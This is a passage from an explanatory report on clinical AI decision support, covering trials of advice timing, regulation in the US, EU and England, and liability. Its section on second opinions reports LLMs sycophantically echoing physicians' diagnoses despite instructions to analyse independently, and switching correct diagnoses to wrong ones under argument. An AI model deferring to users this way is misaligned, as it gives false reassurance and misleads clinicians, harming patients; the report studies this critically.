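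Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and read its suggested diagnoses and next steps before answering. Those in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted the case and their answer into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answer. Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing where it came from, so the percentages below are shares of the available points, not of correct diagnoses.

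| | Average score | Gain over ordinary resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6, so the two orders did not differ reliably. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

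The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. Those physicians considered every case twice, so some might have improved their answers without the advice. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would show how much of the 6.8 points came from the advice.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it was one of several secondary results. The researchers also used a t-test, which treats cases as independent although each physician contributed about four, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

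Even if the advantage is real, it may not hold for a less accurate AI. This one averaged 87% on its own, well above the unaided physicians.

Asking physicians to answer first also shows what the advice changed. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Nobody can count such falls in the AI-first group, because its physicians never gave an unaided answer. A hospital that always shows the advice first will have the same difficulty finding out when the advice misleads staff.

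### A second opinion that followed the first

The model's instructions were to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that it often seemed not to, so they checked 29 answers from the AI-second group, each with three possible diagnoses. For 48% of these answers, all three diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. All three appeared for only 3% when the same answers were compared with lists the AI had produced without seeing any physician's opinion. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% compared with 24%. The answers came from only two of the six cases, but the gap for diagnoses is very unlikely to be due to chance.

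This probably happened because an LLM generates its reply from everything in the conversation. The physician's answer was in the same message as the case, and it remained there even though the LLM was instructed to set it aside. Everett and colleagues connect the result to *sycophancy*, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

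A second opinion of this kind can make a physician more confident than she has reason to be. Suppose her diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and an independent AI agrees with 80% of her right diagnoses and 20% of her wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that she is right rises to 90%. If the AI has read her answer and agrees with 95% of her right diagnoses and 80% of her wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance only to 73%. The agreement looks the same to her in both cases. In the trial, 97% of the AI-second group said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

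The AI-second physicians may have received worse advice as well as later advice, because some of it repeated what they had just written. The researchers scored the AI alone only on answers from the AI-first group, so the trial can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the quality of the advice.

### Right and wrong opinions from the physician

A follow-up, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 versions of eight LLMs on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version answered alone, then again after seeing the reasoning of either an expert or an invented inexperienced clinician. The expert's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one, while the inexperienced clinician's list left it out and came with next steps that could harm the patient.

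The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, on average, after seeing the expert's reasoning. They could have copied it from the expert's list, which would be of little use to a physician who already had the right diagnosis. The inexperienced clinician's reasoning lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, though the effect varied greatly between models.

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happened when a clinician argued with a model about its diagnosis. The table gives the results for three of the model versions or groups of versions.

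| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 without extended reasoning | GPT-5 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often the list includes the correct diagnosis, after wrong reasoning | −29.8 points | −10.4 points | −1.7 to −4.4 points |
| Wrong diagnoses changed to the right one after a correct argument | 100% | 86% | 26% to 28% |
| Right diagnoses changed to a wrong one after an incorrect argument | 97% | 46% | 6% to 7% |

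GPT-4o almost always changed its answer when a physician argued against it, so its agreement was almost no evidence that she was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning was much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. When it did change its answer, the physician had some reason to believe her argument was sound.

On average, 32% of the next steps that expert raters thought could cause a death appeared in at least one of a model's 20 replies to the same case, but only 5% appeared in more than half of the replies. Software could therefore query the model several times and discard the steps that seldom recur, but in the researchers' test this also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps.

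A simpler remedy was to add a sentence saying the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. In the three models tested, this recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to wrong reasoning and kept the gains from expert reasoning. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Physicians who are wrong but confident won't add this sentence themselves, so the software would have to add it for everyone.

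### Each side commits separately

Everett and colleagues wanted the physician and the AI to form independent opinions before the two were compared. Neither arrangement fully achieved this, because the physician had seen the AI's answer in the AI-first group, and the AI had been given the physician's answer in the AI-second group.

A hospital could get both opinions independently by having the software analyse the case without the physician's diagnosis and withhold its result until she has recorded her own. The system would then show her both answers and a comparison. Lopez and colleagues recommend part of this for models that conform easily to the clinician's view, advising clinicians to obtain the model's list before entering their own reasoning.

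Even if the physician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice, the two opinions can share a source. If a patient's chart already says "worsening heart failure", both the physician and the model will start from that label. Writing down a diagnosis first also takes time, and the physician may then defend it. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the dermatologists also answered first, and they adopted correct advice in only a tenth of the cases they had initially got wrong.

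In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that physicians who made their own diagnoses before seeing those of PULSE, an LLM-based system, agreed with it more than physicians who saw its answers from the start. Five junior endocrinologists in China diagnosed 82 cases of rare disease alone, then revised their answers after seeing PULSE's. Another three junior specialists and three trainees saw PULSE's answers along with the cases. The correlation between the physicians' final diagnoses and PULSE's was 0.72 to 0.88 for those who answered first and 0.29 to 0.75 for the others. Accuracy was similar. Physicians who answered first ranked the right diagnosis first in 48% to 56% of cases, and the others did so in 45% to 62%.

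One explanation is that PULSE's answer was the only new information physicians had at the second look, so those who revised a diagnosis had little reason to choose a different one. Someone reading a case for the first time has many other details to consider. The difference could also come from the individuals, since the study had 11 physicians and different people in each arrangement. Still, it shows that a physician can begin with an independent opinion and end up close to the software's.

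### A risk score shown after the plan

In the Dutch MARS-ED trial, physicians saw the RISKINDEX score only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. RISKINDEX uses the patient's age, sex and at least four routine laboratory tests to estimate the risk of death within 31 days. The trial took place in the emergency department of Maastricht University Medical Center.

van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*, describe what happened next. Researchers asked every physician how ill the patient seemed, how worried the physician was, and whether the patient's death within 31 days would come as a surprise. For patients in the intervention group, they then showed the score beside the average risk for someone of the same age and sex. They asked whether it was higher or lower than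 expected and whether the physician wanted to change the plan, for instance by ordering more tests or calling an intensive care specialist.

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on a trial of 1,303 patients, 644 of them in the intervention group. The score predicted death better than the physicians' answers did, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 to 0.76. Yet physicians changed the plan for only one of the 644 patients. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

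The physicians changed only one plan, although the risk score was higher or lower than they expected for about half of the patients, or roughly 330 people. Even allowing for chance, the true rate of change is unlikely to be above 1%.

The physicians formed their opinions without the score, so it could not have anchored them, and a wrong score would have had little chance to harm anyone. No adverse events from the intervention were reported, but this is weak evidence that late advice is safe. The advice changed only one plan in 644, so the absence of reported harm was almost guaranteed, as it would have been if nobody had looked at the score.

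The less favourable reading is that late advice has little effect. By the time the score appeared, the physician had examined the patient and decided what to do, and the score gave her little reason to reconsider. A hospital that bought the score and used it this way would better predict which patients will die but gain little else.

The trial can't show that timing caused the result, because no group saw the score before making its own assessment. A high risk of death also doesn't determine what the physician should do. If a frail man of 90 with advanced cancer has a 40% chance of dying within a month, the physician may already be doing everything he wants. In Everett's trial, advice that named diagnoses and next steps changed many answers even though it came after the physicians' own assessment, but the cases were written and the physicians were explicitly invited to revise. The content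 of the advice may therefore matter as much as its timing. In the trial of the score, the researchers' questions may also have made physicians in both groups think harder about the patient's prognosis, so that the score added less.

### Comments on what the clinician has entered

Software can also comment during a visit, after the clinician has written something down but before decisions are final. Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Kenya, built such a tool into its electronic records. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested it at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Ranji cites this trial in arguing against judging AI by single tasks.

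Most patients at these clinics see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. GPT-4o automatically reviewed what the officers entered during the visit and returned a coloured signal with comments. Green meant no issues, yellow meant minor ones, and red meant that the model classified something in the record as critically wrong or harmful. The officer could accept the advice, change it or ignore it.

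The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome, treatment failure, included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

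The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with the tool and 401 saw officers without it. At another, 90 saw officers with it and 585 saw officers without it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whatever software they use, the raw percentages can be misleading. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

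The tool had a clearer effect on errors in the records. Expert physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan when the officer had the tool. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits at the same chain also linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure.

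Patients were about equally satisfied in both groups. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other died or went into hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

Officers often did not fully follow good advice. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72%, the experts thought the officer's response was not clinically justified. If they were right, the tool's main weakness was that its warnings were too easy to ignore.

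Green signals should be reviewed in a similar way. The tool depended on what officers wrote, including their diagnoses, and when Lopez and colleagues showed models wrong reasoning, GPT-4o lost the most accuracy. This weakness may not carry over to the tool, because criticising a note is a different task from listing diagnoses. If it does, the tool will give green signals to records that contain serious mistakes, and a review of red alerts would not find them.

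### Trading influence against independence

Showing advice before the physician's assessment may give it more influence, but it also makes the physician less likely to catch the software's mistakes. A simple calculation shows when each order is better.

Suppose physicians alone would get 250 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, and the software gets 200 of those right. If the physicians see its advice before making their own assessment, they adopt 75% of these corrections, but also accept 60% of its wrong answers in cases they would otherwise have got right. If they see it afterwards, they adopt 50% of the corrections and only 10% of those wrong answers. The table varies the number of software errors among the 750 cases the physicians would get right alone.

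| Wrong answers among those 750 | Software's overall accuracy | Net gain if shown first | Net gain if shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 120 | 95 |
| 100 | 85% | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 75% | 30 | 80 |

With these invented rates, very accurate software does more good if physicians see its advice before making their own assessment, and less accurate software if they see it afterwards. Real rates could be different. In Maastricht, physicians acted on almost none of the late advice, while in Huang's study late advice seemed to have more influence than early advice. If the software has read the physician's diagnosis, it may also give the right answer for far fewer than 200 of her mistakes. If it did so for only 50, late advice would lead to 25 corrections instead of 100.

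Advice given after the physician's assessment can't help a patient who comes to harm while waiting for that assessment. A triage level has to come first because it determines when the physician arrives. When an ambulance service has too few vehicles, dispatchers also need advice before a physician has assessed the patients. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of software that helps them pick out the patients most likely to deteriorate. Advice to someone at home about whether to seek care can't wait for a physician either, because the patient may never see one.

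An alert about a deteriorating patient on a ward may be useful because no physician is at the bedside. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. After the hospital introduced the alert, fewer inpatients died and the team was called more often. This does not prove that the alert saved lives, but delaying it until a physician had examined the patient would have defeated its purpose.

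Most of these tools can do their job by showing how soon a patient should be seen, without suggesting a diagnosis. A hospital can therefore show the urgency immediately and withhold any suggested diagnosis until the physician has recorded her own. Stanford's deterioration alert worked somewhat like this, since it had a nurse and a physician go through a list of possible causes together. Mrs Doyle's chatbot could have reported the calf pain and the coach journey immediately and held back "worsening heart failure".

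The exception is an illness that physicians can't start treating until they diagnose it. If software flags a possible torn aorta, the physician needs to know before she finishes taking the history, even though the warning may anchor her judgement.

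## What regulators require before a tool is used

Hospitals can decide when their physicians see a tool's advice, but they usually buy tools that someone else designed. Whether a regulator examined the tool first depends on the country. In the United States, it also depends largely on whether clinicians can check the basis of the tool's recommendations. If they can, the software may be exempt from regulation as a medical device, with the clinicians' own review replacing the regulator's.

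### Four conditions for escaping device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long treated software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, and the vendor of a device usually needs the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 Congress exempted decision support that meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains how the agency reads them. In simplified form, they are:

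1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal such as a heart trace, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

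Software that fails any condition remains a device. The exemption excludes software that advises patients directly, but it can cover a triage nurse's software because the FDA counts nurses as health professionals.

The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth condition by stating what the software is for, listing its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in validation. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and which ones are missing. Vendors may use another method if it also lets clinicians review the advice. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the FDA intends to pursue.

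### The January 2026 revision

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version had argued the agency was adding conditions Congress never wrote. The FDA did not ask for public comment on the revision. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

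The largest change concerns software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. It still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". However, the software itself may be estimating what is improbable. If a chatbot were given only Mrs Doyle's breathlessness and her heart failure, "worsening heart failure" could look like the only reasonable diagnosis.

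The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. An FDA graphic for the 2022 guidance listed them among the outputs that make software a device. How the agency treats a score now depends largely on how soon the predicted event would happen. It will not enforce device requirements for a score that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts. If the same score predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Similarly, the FDA is lenient towards a score that predicts the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, but not towards one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action.

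The guidance doesn't set a cutoff between 24 hours and 90 days. The Dutch RISKINDEX score would be hard to classify if a US hospital adopted it. It estimates the risk of death within 31 days, but physicians in Maastricht saw it while deciding what to do for an emergency patient that day.

Software that gives urgent alerts is still regulated as a device. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third condition but still does under the fourth. The agency reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that time pressure worsens automation bias. The new leniency towards single recommendations doesn't apply to these tools, because it covers only software that meets the other conditions.

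### A triage recommender, a sepsis alert and a chatbot

TriageGO probably meets the first two conditions. It uses one set of vital signs, which the FDA does not normally count as a pattern, along with the patient's complaint and known illnesses. But it recommends a single level, and the nurse has to decide quickly. None of the FDA's examples describes software that recommends emergency triage levels, but two are close. The new leniency can apply to software that sorts patients with chronic back pain between ordinary care and a surgeon, but not to software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. An algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre is also a device.

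Choosing between levels 4 and 5 is not urgent for most patients at those levels, but neither the nurse nor the software knows in advance which arrivals are urgent. TriageGO is therefore very likely a device on the FDA's reading.

The sepsis alert is an easier case because the FDA uses it as an example. Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm fails the third or fourth condition. The Epic model may also fail the first, because it rescores patients every 15 minutes and the FDA regards hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern. A better explanation of the score would not change this result, because the clinician would still not have time to study it.

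A chatbot can have some functions that count as medical devices and others that do not. When it tells Mrs Doyle to ring the out-of-hours line, it is advising a patient, so that function is a device in principle. Under separate policies, the FDA leaves some low-risk software for patients alone, and Frier Levitt, a law firm, notes that the January guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. When a chatbot sends the physician a list of diagnoses based on symptoms and test results, as PreA did, that function could go unregulated if the decision is not urgent and the physician can review the basis for the list. If a product does both, the FDA would assess the part that is a device.

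These rules may change soon. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, though the request imposes no new requirements. Its discussion paper classifies these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach. According to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI by autumn 2027.

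### A duty on hospitals to look for discrimination

Device law mostly binds vendors, but hospitals have their own duties under 45 CFR 92.210, an anti-discrimination rule that the Department of Health and Human Services published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule covers health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. Covered programmes must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

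Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* points out that the rule covers paper tools as well as software, including triage flowcharts. In this respect it reaches further than device law. A hospital therefore has to consider the Emergency Severity Index, whose vital-sign limits depend on age, as well as TriageGO, which uses age and sex. It need not stop using either, since age is often a good medical reason to see someone sooner, but it has to check that the tools don't treat patients unfairly because of age.

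Searching by input can miss a biased tool. The care-management score that favoured white patients did not use race, so a hospital that checked its inputs for race would have found nothing. The general ban would still have applied, but to discover the problem the hospital would have had to compare how ill patients of different races were at the same score.

In October 2025 a federal court struck out the parts of the 2024 rule that treated discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination, but other parts still stand, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule* (2026). CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, still contained the duties described here when it was checked in February 2026.

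### The end of the federal model card

Since January 2025, US federal rules have required vendors of certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. This information is often called a *model card*. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of what it must cover: who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the data used to train and test it, and whether it uses particular demographic data. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

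The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has withdrawn both requirements. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model cards and the duty to manage risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027. In early December, vendors are therefore still formally under the old requirements.

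Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified the proposal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. That may be fair at the bedside, where a physician with a breathless patient is unlikely to open a page about training data. But a purchasing committee can read it once on behalf of every physician in the hospital. A good description of how Epic had defined sepsis might have prompted hospitals to test the first version of its model before relying on it. The California Attorney General (2026) compares the cards to nutrition labels, which can also be useful even if most shoppers don't read them.

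Under the change, hospitals must still look for tools that use race, sex or age, but vendors no longer have to say whether their tools do. A large hospital can demand this information in its contract, but a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Vendors who want their tools to stay outside device law still have a reason to describe their data and validation, because the FDA recommends it under the fourth condition.

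### Emergency triage under European law

In the European Union, software can be regulated as a medical device even if a clinician can review its advice. The Medical Device Regulation generally puts software in at least class IIa if the vendor intends it for diagnosis or treatment decisions. The vendor then needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks whether devices meet the rules. The more harm a wrong decision could do, the higher the class and the stricter the checks.

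The AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists AI systems that triage emergency patients, classify emergency calls or decide which ambulance goes first as high-risk because, according to the Act's preamble, they make decisions in situations critical to people's life and health. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if device law requires a notified body to check the device. This includes many sepsis alerts and diagnostic tools.

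The Act doesn't cover paper triage scales, because they aren't AI systems. It may not cover some telephone triage software either, since software that only applies rules people wrote may not count as an AI system. The Act also doesn't define emergency triage precisely enough to settle whether the term includes a chatbot that advises Mrs Doyle at home.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the vendor) must assess and reduce its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, test its accuracy and show that it conforms to the EU AI Act. The provider must then monitor the system and report serious incidents. The hospital, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears dangerous. If the hospital uses the system for triage, it must also tell patients. A public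 hospital must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it (named in the article as automation bias), and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that told its triage nurses to follow the software unless a manager agreed otherwise would probably breach that duty, because the nurses would lack the authority to overrule the software.

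None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (previously August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (previously August 2027). Pinsent Masons explains that the delay gives officials more time to write the standards and guidelines that companies need in order to comply. The earlier date applies to emergency triage, which is listed in Annex III, and the later date to a sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a device. A triage tool that is also a device is high-risk on both grounds, and would presumably have to comply from December 2027.

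The Omnibus also tries to reduce duplication between the Act and device law. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device rules already protect patients at least as well as the Act does, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply there. Providers and deployers must already take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, though the European Union no longer expects them to guarantee any particular level of it.

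### Safety cases in the English health service

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two English standards that divide clinical risk management between the company that makes a health IT system and the organisation that uses it. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must assess how its product could harm patients, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, the hospital or practice must manage the risks of using the product in its own setting. Both standards are compulsory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

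The division is sensible because the same product can be dangerous in one place and not in another. A manufacturer can identify the hazard that a triage tool might give a patient with a lung clot too low a level of urgency, but only the hospital knows that its waiting room has no nurse between two and six in the morning, when nobody would notice the patient getting worse. The standards apply whether or not the software uses AI, so there is no need to decide what counts as an AI system. They don't cover an app that Mrs Doyle downloads herself, unless an NHS organisation has adopted it.

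A hospital can list "nurse follows incorrect recommendation" as a hazard, record "staff training" as the remedy and lower the risk rating without measuring how often nurses follow incorrect recommendations.

NHS England consulted on changes to the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. One reason is that fewer companies now build software in fixed stages with a single release at the end, as HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports. A chatbot's safety assessment may be out of date within months if the company replaces the underlying LLM. The existing standards apply until NHS England issues new versions.

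The UK's separate medical device rules are also under review. They date from 2002 and let manufacturers certify much low-risk software themselves. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the rules, set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care. In October 2026, UK and US regulators were still discussing how to adapt their rules to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

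### Being able to review is not reviewing

The US exemption requires that clinicians be able to review a recommendation, but this protects patients only if clinicians actually review it. There is good reason to doubt that they will. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on PreA's reports, and explanations that exposed a biased model's fault barely helped the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment.

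The FDA recognises automation bias but treats it mainly as a problem of urgent decisions. PreA's patients were not emergencies. Even when a patient's illness does not make a decision urgent, the physician may have little time to review it because other patients are waiting. Suppose a physician sees 25 patients a day, gets four recommendations for each, and needs 30 seconds to review one properly. Reviewing them all would take 50 minutes a day, which she would not have even if the FDA considered none of the decisions urgent.

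Europe's emphasis on awareness may not achieve much more. The students in Lyell's experiment had been warned that alerts could be wrong, but incorrect alerts still misled most of them. The requirement that overseers have real authority seems more useful, because a nurse who notices an error can then act on it.

Even a careful review can miss information that nobody asked about, such as Mrs Doyle's coach journey. The FDA recommends that software flag missing information, but software can do this only for information its designers expected.

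There is still a case for the exemption. Many exempt tools, such as reminders about overdue blood tests, do little harm when they are wrong, and mistakes about chronic back pain can be caught at the next appointment. Requiring clearance for all of them would delay useful software. Hospitals would also still need to test cleared tools themselves, since the same sepsis score meant different things at different hospitals. These are arguments that some tools are safe enough without a regulator's review, but they don't show that clinicians review the tools instead.

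Regulators could ask for evidence on this point. The FDA already notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth condition. In such a test, clinicians could work at their normal speed through cases that include a few wrong recommendations, while testers count how many they catch. If they caught few, the vendor could hardly claim that clinicians' review was an adequate safeguard.

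### Duties in early December 2026

None of the rules in the table requires an individual clinician to review a recommendation before acting on it, but if a patient is harmed, a court may expect the clinician to have done so.

| Rule | Vendor | Hospital or other health organisation | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: exempt decision support | Enable clinicians to review the basis of recommendations; no FDA clearance needed | No duty under the exemption | No duty under the exemption |
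| US: software that is a device | Usually obtain clearance or approval before sale; report serious harm afterwards | Report deaths that the device may have caused | No separate duty when employed by a hospital |
| US: 45 CFR 92.210 | No direct duty | Avoid discrimination; find tools that use race, sex, age and similar inputs; reduce the risk from them | The same duties if she runs a practice that receives federal money |
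| US: certified health records | Provide model cards and manage risks, until the repeal takes effect from 27 December | No direct duty | No direct duty |
| EU: device law | Usually obtain a notified body's certificate before sale; monitor safety afterwards | Mostly set by national law | Mostly set by national law |
| EU: AI Act, already in force | Support staff's understanding of AI | Support staff's understanding of AI | The same duty if she uses AI in her own practice |
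| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 (emergency triage) or August 2028 (AI in devices) | Before sale, control risks, test, document and show conformity; afterwards, monitor and report serious incidents | Assign competent oversight, follow instructions, monitor, keep logs; for triage, inform patients and, in public hospitals, first assess effects on rights | Oversee the system if the hospital assigns her to; a hospital's duties if she uses it in her own practice |
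| England: DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Assess clinical risks, keep safety documents, appoint a clinical safety officer (DCB0129) | Assess and manage risks in its own setting, before and during use (DCB0160) | No direct duty, unless she is the safety officer |
| UK: device law | Certify the device, through an independent body if it is in a higher class; report serious incidents | No general duty to certify a device it buys | No direct duty |

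## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Regulators can act before a tool hurts anyone, but a patient who has been harmed and wants compensation usually has to work out whom to sue and then take them to court.

Mr Novak, an invented 61-year-old patient, arrives at an emergency department at seven in the evening with a fever and a pulse of 112. His wife says he isn't making sense. Triage software recommends level 3, and the nurse clicks "agree". The sepsis software gives him a score of 21, below the hospital's alert threshold of 35, so no alert fires. At nine, a physician looks down the list of waiting patients, sees a level 3 with no alert and goes to somebody else. She reaches Mr Novak at eleven, recognises septic shock within minutes and starts treatment. He survives but loses both feet.

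To win a negligence claim in the United States or Germany, an injured patient must generally prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The duty is rarely in dispute once a hospital has accepted a patient. Causation may be the hardest element to prove, whichever party the patient sues.

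### Proving that the delay mattered

Courts normally ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose one in five patients like Mr Novak lose their feet even with immediate treatment. If each hour of delay raises that risk by 4%, the figure Dutta and colleagues cite for sepsis deaths, a four-hour delay raises it from 20% to about 23%. About 20 of every 23 patients who lost their feet after such a delay would therefore have lost them anyway.

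Mr Novak would lose on those figures alone. He needs an expert to show that his case was different, perhaps because his blood pressure was still normal at seven and he didn't go into shock until about ten. Some US states also compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but English courts generally don't in cases like this.

He must also show that a higher triage level would have brought a physician sooner. The hospital's lawyers could cite Kaiser's average delay of only eight minutes for undertriaged high-acuity patients. The department's log for that evening would be better evidence, and the average would be irrelevant if level 2 patients who arrived at about seven saw a physician within 20 minutes.

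### What a reasonable physician would have done

Physicians traditionally had to show the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Courts in some US jurisdictions now ask instead what a reasonable physician would have done, according to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Mr Novak's best argument is that his pulse, his fever and a note about his confusion were one click away at nine o'clock. The physician would reply that nobody opens every chart on a full list, and that triage exists so that she doesn't have to. Expert witnesses would probably support her, unless the list displayed his vital signs.

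Her position would be different if the software had advised her about a patient in her care. Tobia and colleagues tested how jurors might judge such a case. In March 2020, they asked a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults to read one of four versions of a story, and analysed 1,356 responses. In the story, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and in every version the dose she gives harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

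Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and have no lay juries in these cases.

| Average rating (higher means more reasonable) | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
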